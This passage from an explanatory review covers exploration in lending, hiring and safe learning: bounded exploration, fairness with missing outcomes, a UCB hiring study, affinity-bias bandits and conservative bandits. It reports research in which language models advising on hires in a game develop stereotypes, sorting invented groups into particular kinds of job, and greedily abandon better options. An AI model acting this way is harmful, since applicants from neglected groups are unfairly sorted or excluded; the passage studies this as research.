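The lender sets the depth of the band by choosing a reference point among the scores of bad borrowers. Suppose it estimates that the cut-off is at the 80th percentile of those scores. If it chooses the 60th percentile as the reference point, the band extends down to the 40th, which puts the reference point in the middle. If the estimates are right, half of the bad borrowers in the band will score below the reference point. If more than half do, the lender's estimate of their scores is too high, and the lender lowers it. A reference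 point at the 50th percentile would extend the band down to the 20th.

Yang and colleagues prove that this eventually corrects the estimates if the scores have a single peak and the lender has only one number to learn about each distribution. The cut-off must also stay between the reference points for bad and good borrowers. Real lenders are uncertain about much more than one number, which limits where the guarantee applies.

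In simulations, exploring at every score corrected the estimates faster than bounded exploration and led to fewer wrong decisions overall. Bounded exploration did better when the researchers gave mistakes far from the cut-off exponentially more weight. Whether limiting exploration is worthwhile therefore depends on how much worse it is to lend to someone far below the cut-off than to someone just below it.

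They also tested the method on US census records, using it to predict who earned more than \$50,000. The estimates improved for both White and non-White people. But the data included only 1,080 non-White high earners, and the estimate for them was still wrong when the records ran out. It became accurate only after the researchers added artificial records. Exploration may therefore take longest to help a small group, even if that group needs it most.

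A lender can also make the trials smaller. *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing* (Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh, 2025) adds the option of a small loan for applicants in the band. This limits the loss from a default but gives less reliable information, because someone may repay a small loan and then default on a large one. In the paper's experiments, which assumed that half of the bad borrowers would repay the small loan, learning was slower but the total loss was lower. Employers could use internships or short contracts in the same way.

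### Setting exploration by group

Exploring a band below the cut-off doesn't guarantee that the system learns enough about every group. *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis, 2024) separates the kinds of applicant for whom the lender has many outcomes from those for whom it has few. A trained model decides on applicants from the kinds with many outcomes. The lender accepts a limited number of the other applicants at random, so that every kind has some chance of being accepted.

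The limit comes from a cap on the share of accepted applicants who default. Suppose the cap is 15%, and the lender accepts 1,000 familiar applicants, of whom it expects 100 to default. It can accept up to 58 unfamiliar applicants. Even if all 58 default, the expected total is 158 defaults among 1,058 borrowers, or 14.9%. As the lender gets better at judging familiar applicants, it can accept more unfamiliar ones.

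Keswani and colleagues then adjust the random choices to favour groups that make up a large share of the unfamiliar region, so groups neglected in past decisions get more of the trials.

Yang and colleagues tested this on newer census data from about 251,000 Californians, 93% White and 7% Black, again with income standing in for creditworthiness. Each good decision gained 200 and each bad one lost 500. The table compares their method with three that had a fairness rule requiring similar acceptance rates. The last column shows the gap between the two groups in the share of qualified people accepted.

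| Method | Average revenue per round, in thousands | Accepted people who were unqualified | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness rule, no deliberate exploration | 71.1 | 14% | 11 points |
| Fairness rule, exploration not adjusted by group | 73.0 | 15% | 8 points |
| Fairness rule, exploration adjusted by group | 74.1 | 15% | 6 points |
| Yang and colleagues' method | −14.7 | 35% | 12 points |

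The differences among the top three rows are small compared with the standard errors, which are about 12,000 for revenue in the two exploring versions and 4 to 8 points for the gap. The results suggest that exploring by group helps, and are fairly good evidence that it needn't be expensive with a cap on bad decisions.

The last row calls for some caution. At these prices, a lender loses money once more than 29% of the people it accepts are unqualified, so a method without a cap can easily do badly. Keswani and colleagues also ran the comparison themselves, on data that may not have met the rival method's assumptions. On a much smaller set of German credit records, Yang and colleagues' method again lost money on average, but its results varied so much that the loss is weak evidence against it.

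### Why a fairness rule does not fill the gap

Many institutions try to protect groups by adding a fairness rule to the model, but the rule can appear satisfied while the system wrongly rejects many people. Suppose a bank gets 1,000 applications from each of two groups, accepts 300 from each, and sees 270 of those repay. The bank's records show identical acceptance and repayment rates for the two groups. But if 30 of the rejected applicants in the first group would have repaid, and 330 in the second, the bank has accepted 90% of the good borrowers in the first group and only 45% in the second.

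Requiring the bank to accept the same share of good borrowers from each group would address the right problem, but the bank can't check from its own records whether it meets that requirement. Keswani and colleagues therefore apply fairness rules to exploration as well as to ordinary decisions, since a rule that covers only the familiar region doesn't protect applicants outside it.

A fairness rule that lowers one group's cut-off also produces new data, because the bank sees outcomes for people it would have rejected before. But these are the highest-scoring of those people, and the bank still learns nothing about the rest. Yang and colleagues show that the lower cut-off also leaves a narrower band for their method to explore, so the bank corrects its estimates for that group more slowly.

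Another approach is to predict the missing outcomes. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* estimates fairness from the observed outcomes plus an allowance for errors in the predicted ones. In partly artificial tests, the resulting system did about as well as one given every true outcome. But the method relies on the predictor's confidence, and a predictor with almost no data on a group may be confident in wrong predictions about it.

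### Signs to check

An operator can look for lock-in by checking four things separately for each group.

| What to check | Pattern that suggests lock-in | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Number of observed outcomes | Almost no new outcomes come from the group, although its members keep applying | Most applicants turn down their offers |
| Width of uncertainty | The system rejects the group although its plausible success rates extend well above the cut-off | The group really does perform worse, but there is little data |
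| Acceptance over time | Acceptance falls with each retraining, and few new outcomes explain why | The applicants or the job requirements have changed |
| Random sample of rejected cases | They do much better than the system predicted | The sample is too small, or its members got extra help |

An average doesn't show how uncertain it is. Suppose the employer's software estimates a 40% success rate for each of two colleges, the first from five past hires and the second from 500. A standard 95% interval runs from about 12% to 77% for the first college and from 36% to 44% for the second. Only the second is clearly below the 50% cut-off. These intervals assume that earlier results didn't affect the number of hires. Where they did, Denrell's work suggests that the true rate is more likely to be higher than the estimate.

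The random sample is the strongest check because it supplies the missing outcomes. If 60% of a rejected college's graduates would succeed, there is less than a 2% chance that fewer than 50 of 100 hires chosen at random from that college will succeed. If only 40% would succeed, the employer makes about 60 bad hires to confirm that its software was right. Lenders can reduce the cost of such a test by making small loans, and employers can do so by offering short contracts.

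The operator should draw the sample within each group and record the probability of choosing each person. If a group makes up 7% of rejected applicants, a random sample of 100 will include only about seven of its members. Groups can also be too broad. A system may accept many older applicants and many graduates of a certain college, but never an older graduate of that college. Checking every combination of traits isn't practical, because most would have too few people for a useful sample.

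### When the recorded outcomes are wrong

Exploration corrects lock-in because new outcomes are more accurate than the old estimate, but it doesn't help if the recorded outcomes are biased. Suppose 60% of a college's graduates do well in the job, but prejudiced managers record only 45% of them as successes. After five hires, the software may accept or reject the college by luck. After 500, its estimate will be close to 45%, with an interval from about 41% to 49%, and it will reject the college with high confidence. Hiring a random sample of rejected graduates would seem to confirm the decision, because the same managers would rate them.

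Policing has the same problem if officers record minor offences in one neighbourhood that they would ignore in another. Ensign and colleagues correct for extra patrols by discarding some records, but this doesn't change which offences officers choose to record. They assume that both discovered and reported incidents match the true crime rates, and they warn that their correction may fail if this isn't so.

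To detect biased outcomes, the operator needs a measure that doesn't depend on the people who judged them. For example, an employer could compare managers' ratings with sales figures. If graduates of one college sell as much as their colleagues but get lower ratings, the employer should investigate the ratings before it explores further.

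## Hiring: evidence on too little exploration and on correcting it

Much of the evidence on neglected groups comes from simulations and small experiments, but one study of hiring uses a large employer's records to compare an exploring model with a greedy model and with the recruiters who made the real decisions.

In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) studied 88,666 applications made from January 2016 to April 2019 for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs at a Fortune 500 company. The firm's recruiters decide whom to interview based on online applications alone, and reject about 95% of applicants. About one interview in ten leads to a hire, and each interview takes skilled employees away from other work.

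Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants but under 5% of hires, or fewer than 30 people in over three years. A model trained on these records has very few examples of successful applicants from either group.

### A bonus for unusual applicants

The researchers compared the recruiters' choices with those of two models. Both models started with the outcomes of 2,617 interviews from 2016 and 2017, then chose among the 39,947 people who applied from January 2018 on. Each month, each model picked as many applicants as the recruiters had interviewed. The researchers retrained the models after every 100 applicants.

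The supervised model predicts how likely an applicant is to receive and accept an offer if interviewed, then selects the applicants with the highest predictions. This rule is greedy, but the model is retrained regularly, so there are more chances for its errors to be corrected than with many commercial models. Li and colleagues note that firms commonly train a model once and keep using it.

The other model uses an upper confidence bound (UCB), which adds an exploration bonus to the same kind of prediction:

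$$\text{score}(x) = \hat{P}(\text{hired} \mid x) + \alpha\sqrt{(x-\bar{x})^\top V^{-1}(x-\bar{x})}, \qquad V = \sum_j (x_j-\bar{x})(x_j-\bar{x})^\top$$

Here $x$ lists the applicant's features, such as education, work history, race and gender, and $\bar{x}$ is the average applicant. The matrix $V$ adds up how much the people in the training data differ from that average. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 1.96, the multiplier in a standard 95% confidence interval.

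Suppose the only feature is whether someone studied theatre, and 10% of the 2,617 past interviewees did. The bonus is then 0.115 for a theatre graduate and 0.013 for everyone else. Since about 10% of interviewees get hired, the bonus would roughly double a typical theatre graduate's score. With four times as many records, both bonuses would halve.

| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Asian | White | Estimated share hired |
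|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 56.8% | 33.8% | 10% |
| Supervised model | 4.2% | 55.5% | 40.2% | 32% |
| UCB model | 24.3% | 42.6% | 33.0% | 27% |
| UCB model without race or gender | 14.1% | 63.3% | 22.6% | Slightly below 27% |
| Supervised model with a quota | 18.6% | 57.7% | 23.7% | About 10% |
| *All applicants, for comparison* | 13.3% | 58.2% | 28.5% | |

Compared with the recruiters, the supervised model more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees, while the UCB model more than doubled it. Women made up 41% of the supervised model's choices and 38% of the UCB model's, against 34% of the recruiters'. By these estimates, the firm needs ten interviews per hire with its recruiters' choices, 3.7 with the UCB model's and 3.1 with the supervised model's.

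Nobody programmed the UCB model to increase diversity. Its bonus depends on every feature, so a White applicant with an unusual career can also get a large bonus. Black and Hispanic applicants' bonuses were only slightly larger on average, but this probably still affected who got interviews, because the model picks only about one applicant in 18 and small differences in score can decide who is picked.

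### Estimating outcomes that nobody observed

The demographic shares are simple counts, but the hiring rates are harder to determine because nobody knows whether the firm would have hired someone whom a model picked but the recruiters rejected. Li and colleagues handled these missing outcomes in three ways.

One approach was to look only at applicants who had been interviewed. The researchers ranked them by each model's score and by an estimate of how much recruiters favoured them, then compared the top halves of the rankings. The firm had hired 17% of the people who were in only the UCB model's top half, compared with 6% of those who were in only the recruiters' top half. This comparison uses real outcomes, but it could be unfair to the recruiters, who may have already rejected terrible candidates whom the models would have scored highly.

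The researchers also applied inverse propensity weighting, the method used to evaluate new policies from Microsoft's logs. Recruiters don't record the probability of choosing each applicant, so the researchers had to estimate it from past decisions. This method produced the 32% and 27% in the table.

Weighting works only if recruiters had no useful information that is missing from the data. That is plausible here because they saw little beyond the online form, although they did see some details the models lacked, such as which university someone attended rather than just its rank. The method also requires that recruiters had some chance of choosing each kind of person the models picked, and the estimated probabilities were all above zero.

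The last way used the firm's random assignment of applicants to recruiters, who varied in leniency. A recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency approved 50% more people than one at the 25th. If recruiters could spot strong candidates using information missing from the data, the people approved by stricter recruiters should have done better in their interviews. They didn't, which supports the weighting method.

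The random assignment also identifies borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they had a lenient recruiter. The firm hired 8.5% of those with above-average UCB scores and 6.3% of the rest. This difference is in the same direction as the other results, but the standard errors are 2.6 and 1.2 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The evidence that the models beat the recruiters comes mainly from the other two methods.

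### Hiding race and imposing a quota

An employer may not want its software to use race or gender, or may not be allowed to. Without this information, the UCB model still chose more Black and Hispanic people than the recruiters did, but the increase was much smaller.

Asian applicants gained the most from hiding race from the model. When race was included, being Asian was a common feature that reduced an applicant's bonus. Without race, their less common educational and work backgrounds made them look more unusual. The model also began to put more weight on a top university when the applicant was Asian. Hiding a feature therefore changes both the model's predictions and which people it explores, in ways the employer may not be able to guess.

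Li and colleagues also tried a quota that required the supervised model's choices to match the make-up of each group of 100 applicants. The estimated hiring rate fell to about 10%. They explain that the quota allowed about one Black or Hispanic interviewee per round, whether the round had several strong candidates or none.

The change in who got interviews is unlikely to explain a drop this large. Compared with the supervised model's free choices, about 17 of every 100 places went to someone from a different group. Even if none of those 17 people could have been hired, replacing average picks with them would reduce the hiring rate only from 32% to about 27%. The rest of the drop presumably comes from the rigid timing or noise in the estimates, so the result is weak evidence about more flexible quotas.

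### How much the study supports exploration

Because the study is retrospective, the models could learn only from applicants whom recruiters had interviewed. Li and colleagues imagine a UCB model that selects 50 theatre graduates when recruiters interviewed only five. The model learns from just those five, so it stays more uncertain about theatre graduates than a live system would and selects more of them in the next round. The 24.3% share of Black and Hispanic interviewees may therefore be higher than a live system would have produced.

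It would be worse if the five were unusually good, because the model would become too optimistic about all theatre graduates. The researchers reply that comparing strict and lenient recruiters shows no such hidden selection. They expect the retrospective and live versions to reach the same conclusions with enough data.

The supervised model also has the higher estimated hiring rate. The researchers argue that exploration sacrifices the most early on, and that 16 months is a short time to make up the loss. By the end of the period the two models' estimated rates were almost the same, but this was because the supervised model's rate seemed to fall rather than because the UCB model's rose. The estimates are too noisy to establish that either model has the higher rate.

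Li and colleagues also acknowledge that they saw no evidence of either model learning during the study. This is a serious gap, because exploration is meant to improve later decisions. To examine learning, they ran simulations in which one group's hiring rate rose steadily to 100% during 2018. When that group was Black applicants, the UCB model detected the improvement much sooner than the supervised model, which rarely selected them. The simulations confirm that the mechanism works, but real groups change far more slowly.

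The UCB model's effect on diversity might not last, either. As the bonus shrinks, the model relies more on its predictions, so it will stop favouring a group that turns out to be weaker. The researchers accept this. In simulations where a minority group's hiring rate fell, the model selected far fewer of its members. In the real data, the share of Black and Hispanic people it chose did not trend downward over the 16 months. This is mildly encouraging, but the share could also have held up because the model was learning slowly and still exploring.

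Perhaps the most important limitation is that "quality" means the firm offered someone a job and that person accepted, so a prejudiced interviewer could make good candidates look bad. The researchers present their results as showing whether a model can meet the firm's standards. They got similar results when they trained the models to predict offers instead of hires, but the same people decide who gets an offer.

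Job performance would be a better test, but only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had performance ratings. Among hires with usable records, those whom recruiters had favoured were less likely to get top ratings. Those with high scores from either model generally did somewhat better, though most of these relationships were too weak to distinguish from chance. The data show no sign that recruiters were passing over easy hires to get better workers, but everyone in this small sample had already passed the firm's interviews.

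The study gives good evidence that this firm could have interviewed many more Black and Hispanic people while hiring a larger share of its interviewees. It doesn't show that exploration improved later decisions. Showing that would require a live trial over several years.

### When no single employer wants to explore

A firm may have little reason to pay for such exploration, since other employers can benefit from what it learns. Junpei Komiyama and Shunya Noda analyse this problem in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (2020). *Statistical discrimination* means judging individuals by an employer's beliefs about their group.

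In Komiyama and Noda's model, firms don't know how workers' visible characteristics relate to skill, and each firm cares only about making the best hire now. As a result, firms can underestimate a minority group indefinitely, and the risk is greater when one group is much smaller than the other.

They consider two remedies. One is a subsidy, based on UCB, for hiring people whose prospects are uncertain. The other is the *Rooney Rule*, named after a policy in American football, which requires firms to interview at least one minority candidate for each opening. Both can be temporary because the problem in the model is missing data, and it goes away once firms have enough.

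Li and colleagues cite some evidence from real employers that fits this account. A 2017 study by Conrad Miller found that temporary affirmative action led to lasting gains in minority employment. Employers may have kept hiring minority workers because they had learned that these workers did well, but the gains could also have come from other lasting effects of the policy, such as new recruitment networks.

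### When hiring changes the judges

More data may not help if new employees judge the next applicants. People tend to favour those who resemble them (*affinity bias*), so as a group's share of the workforce grows, its applicants may start to look better even though their ability hasn't changed.

Faw, Caramanis and Hoffmann (2025), in *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback*, model this by treating each group as an arm. The average rating that a hiring committee gives group $i$ is

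$$\text{average rating}_i = \mu_i \times f(\text{group } i\text{'s share of the committee})$$

where $\mu_i$ is the group's real average value and $f$ never falls as the share grows. The firm wants the highest real value but sees only the ratings.

In the simplest case, $f$ equals the share. Suppose group 1 has a real value of 0.4 and 100 committee members, while group 2 has a real value of 0.6 and ten members. Group 1's average rating is 0.4 × 100/110 = 0.36, and group 2's is 0.6 × 10/110 = 0.05. The worse group is rated almost seven times as high, and hiring more of its members raises its ratings further.

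Standard UCB can fail here because its exploration bonus corrects only for having too few ratings, and these ratings are also wrong. Faw and colleagues prove that its regret can grow linearly. In their simulations, it sometimes settled on the worse group even when the committee started with more members of the better one.

If the firm knew the exact bias, it could divide each rating by the group's share. For group 2 that means multiplying by 11, which also multiplies the variance of the noise by 121. Inverse propensity weighting also inflates variance when propensities are small.

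A better method is to hire equally from every group still under consideration and drop a group only when its ratings are clearly lower. The bias becomes more equal as the groups' shares do. With equal shares, the ratings in the example average 0.2 for group 1 and 0.3 for group 2, so the better group is rated higher. Faw and colleagues prove that this method achieves logarithmic regret if it runs long enough, even when the firm doesn't know how strong the bias is.

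The equal shares shrink both the ratings and the differences between groups. With four groups, the differences are a quarter of their real size, so detecting them takes about 16 times as many hires. The version with the proof is impractical for nearly all employers because, in a run of 100,000 hires, its first round alone would take more than 3,000 people from each group. The guarantee also assumes that the committee's initial imbalance is small compared with the length of the run.

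The model ignores differences between individuals within a group, and it uses no data from real committees. Still, it suggests a risk for the UCB model in *Hiring as Exploration*, which learns from interviewers' decisions. If the interviewers favour people like themselves, the UCB model could explore a neglected group and then wrongly rate its members as weak. An employer could reduce this risk by having people from outside the team assess some candidates.

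### The hiring game

Bai and colleagues' fictional-city experiments showed that people can form stereotypes about groups that don't differ. A later version turned the city into a hiring game, and researchers then gave the game to language models.

*Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a game in which the player advises a mayor on filling 40 vacancies. Each vacancy has four applicants, one from each of four invented groups: the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The jobs fall into four kinds, depending on how much warmth and competence people associate with them. Doctors, for example, rank high on both and janitors low on both. The player learns immediately whether each hire succeeded and earns a point if it did.

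Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the player doesn't know this. A language model learns during the game without being retrained, because its earlier choices and their results stay in the conversation.

The main measure is the *stratification index*, which shows how narrowly each group's hires are concentrated among the four kinds of job:

$$\text{SI} = 2 - \text{average over groups of } H(p_g)$$

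Here $p_g$ is the distribution of group $g$'s hires among the four kinds of job, and $H$ is entropy, this time in bits. The index is zero if every group's hires are spread evenly and 2 if each group gets only one kind of job. Random assignment gives an index above zero because each group gets only about ten jobs, which rarely divide evenly.

The table's last column converts the index into a more intuitive number. For example, a group spread evenly over two kinds of job has an index of 1.

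| Who chose | Stratification index | Equivalent number of job kinds per group |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 | 3.4 |
| People | 0.84 | 2.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, with written reasoning | 0.89 | 2.2 |
| Average of frontier models | 1.39 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without written reasoning | 1.79 | 1.2 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 | 1.1 |

The frontier models, the leading ones at the time of the tests, sorted the groups much more strictly than people did. Wu and colleagues presented the study at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2026, with the same averages for people and models.

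The stereotypes came mostly from chance results during the game. A model might hire the Tufa as doctors in one run and as janitors in another, as people did. Claude Sonnet 4 without written reasoning was a partial exception, because its assignments varied much less between runs. Some of its high score may therefore reflect a fixed preference, perhaps for certain names or for the order in which the groups appeared.

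Newer and larger models generally scored higher than their predecessors. Claude Sonnet 4's index was more than eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller, older model that scored about the same as random assignment. Yet newer models usually do better on standard tests for bias, which consist of isolated questions. An employer that tests a model only on separate résumés could therefore miss biases that develop when the model is given the results of its decisions.

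The index measures how strictly a player sorts groups into different jobs, not whether the player excludes a group. A player who gave all 40 jobs to the Tufa would spread them evenly over the four kinds of job, so the Tufa would contribute zero to the index. The game is therefore evidence of job segregation, which isn't quite the same as the lock-in that keeps a college's graduates from getting hired at all.

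The game also doesn't show that the models were bad at maximizing points, because sorting the groups lost nothing, as in the earlier experiments.

### What reduced the sorting

Wu and colleagues tried many ways to make the models treat the groups more equally.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| More random word choice (higher *temperature*) | A significant reduction in only one of four models, from Qwen, and only to 0.91 |
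| Written reasoning before each choice | Lower scores for most frontier models, but often not significantly |
| Success rate cut from 90% to 10% | Large reductions for some models, but few reached the level of random assignment |
| Instructions or statements about fairness | Some reductions, but inconsistent |
| A bonus for varied hiring | Nearly all models scored below random assignment |

Higher temperature probably did little because the models were already confident. If a model is 1,000 times as likely to answer "Tufa" as "Aima", raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 still leaves it 100 times as likely to answer "Tufa". The model becomes slightly more erratic but hardly explores. When the models wrote out their reasoning, the higher temperature turned their output into gibberish after several rounds.

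The models explored more when the success rate was lower, because failures gave them a reason to try someone else. With written reasoning, for example, Llama 4 Maverick scored only 0.31. But an employer can't make jobs harder just to increase exploration. When each job had a more realistic success rate, between 6% and 87%, GPT-4o scored 0.82 without written reasoning and 0.60 with it.

More information about individuals can also help. In a related task, the models placed refugees from four small ethnic groups in Canadian cities. Adding each person's age and education reduced the index by an average of 0.70. Adding irrelevant details, such as hair colour and tattoo shape, also made the models rely less on ethnicity, reducing the index by 0.42. Real résumés contain far more information than the hiring game, so the game probably exaggerates how much a model would rely on group membership.

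The most effective change was to pay for variety. The mayor added a bonus of

$$\frac{1}{1+n}$$

to the reward for each hire, where $n$ is the number of people from the same group whom the player had already hired for that kind of job. The first Aima doctor therefore earned an extra point, and the next Aima hired for a similar job earned half a point. Only Gemini's model kept sorting the groups strongly.

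This result is unsurprising, because rotating through the groups was now the best way to earn points. It shows that most of the models follow an explicit incentive, not that they became better at judging when to explore. Still, employers can use the finding that a precise incentive worked much better than a general request to be fair.

The bonus would reduce the number of successful hires if the groups really differed. If three groups succeeded 90% of the time and the fourth only 40%, a player who knew these rates and wanted the most points would give the fourth group one of every ten vacancies of each kind. If the fourth group succeeded 80% of the time, it would get two. The bonus therefore limits how often the player hires from a much weaker group. It depends only on the number of past hires, whereas a UCB bonus also reflects how much data the system has overall and doesn't reward variety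 for its own sake.

### Language models in ordinary bandit problems

The hiring game can't show whether a language model misses better options by exploring too little, because its options are all equally good. Ordinary bandit tests can show this because one arm is better than the others. According to Wu and colleagues' summary of earlier research, models tend to keep choosing the option that first brings success, even if it isn't the best.

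*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), by Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with many different prompts. The models were given the history of their choices but no further training. Only GPT-4 explored reliably, and only when it both reasoned in writing and received a history that outside software had summarized as the number of trials and average reward for each arm.

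Thomas Schmied and colleagues similarly found in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) that Google's Gemma 2 models settled on a few actions too early. The models often described what a good exploration rule would do, then failed to do it. Reinforcement learning on the models' own written reasoning increased their exploration, but they still didn't explore enough.

Training language models on bandit problems can also improve their average results without removing the danger of lock-in. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that trained models did about as well as UCB and Thompson sampling. But much of the gain came from more skilful exploitation, and the trained models were more likely than untrained ones to abandon the best arm early and never return. A good average can hide some very bad runs, as it can with standard bandit algorithms, which occasionally have very large losses.

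These studies all used models that have since been replaced, so their scores don't describe current products. Still, the trend in the hiring game is a reason not to assume that greater capability has solved the problem. For now, an employer that uses a language model to read résumés would do better to let ordinary software record the outcomes, calculate the uncertainty and decide when to explore. That software can also log propensities, which a model's written reasons don't provide.

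### Exploration in commercial hiring tools

There is little public evidence that commercial hiring tools explore on purpose. Most vendors keep their methods secret. Li and colleagues found no reports of firms using bandit methods to hire, and several industry sources said their own tools used supervised learning.

They also describe two common practices that can make lock-in worse. Some vendors train a model to imitate recruiters' decisions, so it learns whom recruiters chose rather than who would have done well. Others count everyone who didn't get an interview as a failure. Suppose 100 people apply from one college, two get interviews and one gets the job. The hiring rate among interviewees is 50%, but the second practice records it as 1%. Each further rejection then lowers the recorded rate and counts against the college.

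*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public data on a deployed tool. It analyses 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used software from pymetrics between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current workers from random people in the pymetrics database, and recommended applicants who scored above 0.5.

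The pymetrics model gives high scores to applicants who play the games as current employees do. This is almost the opposite of the UCB model in *Hiring as Exploration*, which gives a bonus to applicants unlike past interviewees. The pymetrics model also gives the same applicant the same score every time, so it never recommends a low-scoring applicant at random. If an employer later retrains it on newer staff, the previous version will probably have recommended most of them.

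Overall, the software recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio of these rates is 0.90, and US regulators may investigate ratios below 0.8. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each job separately, they found a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants in 10.6% of the jobs with enough data. About a quarter of applications from Black applicants went to these jobs. These disparities show why an overall average isn't enough to find neglected groups, but they don't prove a lack of exploration, because they could have other causes.

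When employers use the same vendor, they can also lose a kind of accidental exploration. If they judge applicants independently, someone whom one firm wrongly rejects may get a job at another and prove the first firm wrong. Among people who applied for ten jobs through pymetrics, the software rejected 4% for all ten, more than would be expected from independent decisions. In a simulation, applicants had to apply for 25 jobs to bring their risk of being rejected for every one below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

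These records end in 2022, and newer tools increasingly use language models. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) cites a survey in which 62% of UK companies said they used AI for hiring. It also tested models from ten providers on pairs of candidate profiles and found that many shared biases. For instance, after the training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant, models were 3.6% less likely to hire older workers. The models made each decision separately and got no feedback, so the test measures existing bias rather than exploration. But if many employers share a bias against older workers, fewer will hire the people who could show that it is wrong.

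A language model that reads each résumé separately and never sees what happens to the people it recommends will neither develop new stereotypes, as the models in the hiring game did, nor correct its old ones. The risk changes if the vendor gives the model a memory of past hires or retrains it on their results, and outsiders usually can't tell whether the vendor has done either. In *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues describe hiring tools as widely used, highly consequential and opaque to the public, and call for more independent research.

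## Limiting harm while a system explores

Later decisions can make up for a wasted job interview or an unclicked headline, but not for a trial that kills someone or wrecks a machine. *Safe exploration* means exploring within stated limits on harm while the system is still learning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists it as one of five practical research problems in preventing accidents. Its example is an office cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

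### Why regret is the wrong measure

Theorists usually call a learning rule successful if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. A rule whose total regret is the square root of the number of rounds passes this test. But if each unit of regret is a fatal accident, the rule causes 100 of them in 10,000 rounds and 1,000 in a million. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) points out that the usual goal implicitly assumes catastrophe is impossible. It defines catastrophe as any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error.

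They propose a measure that multiplies instead of adding. Let $\mu_t$ be the system's chance of avoiding catastrophe in round $t$ if none has happened yet, and let $\mu_t^m$ be the same chance for a trusted human, the *mentor*. Regret is then

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t^m - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t$$

Suppose the mentor never causes a catastrophe and the system avoids one with probability 99.99% in each round. The system's average shortfall is only 0.0001 per round, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe over 10,000 rounds is 37%, so its regret is 0.63. To have a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe over those rounds, it would have to keep the risk to about one in a million per round.

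### Where the knowledge comes from

A better measure doesn't identify which actions are dangerous. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues explain in *Trial without Error* (2017) that a system learning purely by trial and error will avoid a catastrophic action only after trying it or something similar.

Ordinary exploration rules do not prevent harm, because they try unfamiliar actions whether or not those actions are dangerous. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that an agent must keep trying everything to be sure of eventually performing as well as possible in any environment and that, under one further assumption, such an agent ends up either destroyed or unable even to destroy itself.

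People avoid many dangers by learning about them secondhand. Amodei and colleagues note that someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a book instead of a tiger. Each method below relies on somebody giving the system knowledge that it would otherwise have to gain through dangerous exploration.

| Method | Knowledge that somebody supplies | What the limit covers |
|---|---|---|
| Performance floor | How well the usual action performs | The expected total so far, at every round |
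| Cost limit | Which events count as harm, and how much is acceptable | The average over many runs |
| Expansion from a safe start | One safe setting, and how smoothly results vary | Every trial, with high probability |
| Keeping a way back | A rough map of the surroundings | The chance of getting home when exploration stops |
| Filter | A written safety rule and a rough model of the environment | Every action, if the model is right |
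| Human blocking | A person's judgement | Every action that the person recognizes as dangerous in time |

Developers can also move dangerous trials into a simulator. The system's knowledge then comes from whoever built the simulator, or from the records used to train it. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) reports that agents trained entirely inside a learned simulator entered no unsafe states during training, while an agent trained in the environment itself took about 50,000 unsafe steps. The simulator-trained agents could not have entered any real unsafe states, because they never acted outside the simulator during training. *SafeDojo* (2026) also trains robots on simulated attempts and reports good results in physical trials, so what is learned in simulation can carry over. But a learned simulator is a poor guide to dangers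 missing from its training records, and Saunders and colleagues argue that nobody can simulate people accurately enough for many tasks.

### A floor under performance

A company may be willing to explore as long as it never falls far behind its usual method. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, write this requirement as

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} \mu(a_s) \ge (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\, t \quad \text{for every round } t$$

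where $\mu_0$ is the average reward of the usual action, the *baseline*, and $\alpha$ is the share of it that the company is prepared to lose. The outside knowledge is $\mu_0$, which the company has from long use of the baseline.

Suppose the baseline succeeds 60% of the time and the company accepts 5% fewer successes over 1,000 rounds. The baseline alone would bring 600 successes, so the company accepts losing up to 30. In the worst case, a new action always fails and loses an average of 0.6 successes per trial, so the company can try it 30/0.6 = 50 times.

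The floor applies at every round, so the company cannot run all 50 trials at the start, as it could if the floor applied only to the final total. The system has to build up a reserve first. Each baseline round adds 0.03 successes to the reserve, and a trial that is certain to fail uses up 0.57. The system therefore needs 19 baseline rounds for each trial, which limits it to about one trial in every 20 rounds.

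Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, does this accounting automatically. In each round, the UCB rule proposes an action. The algorithm then estimates the total reward so far pessimistically, using the lower end of each action's confidence interval, and takes the proposed action only if this estimate would stay above the floor. Otherwise it plays the baseline. Good results loosen the restriction. If the data show that the new action succeeds at least 40% of the time, every trial of it, including past ones, uses up only 0.17 instead of 0.57.

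The floor is a sensible way to protect revenue, but it protects people only weakly because it limits the expected total loss and not the harm a single trial can do.

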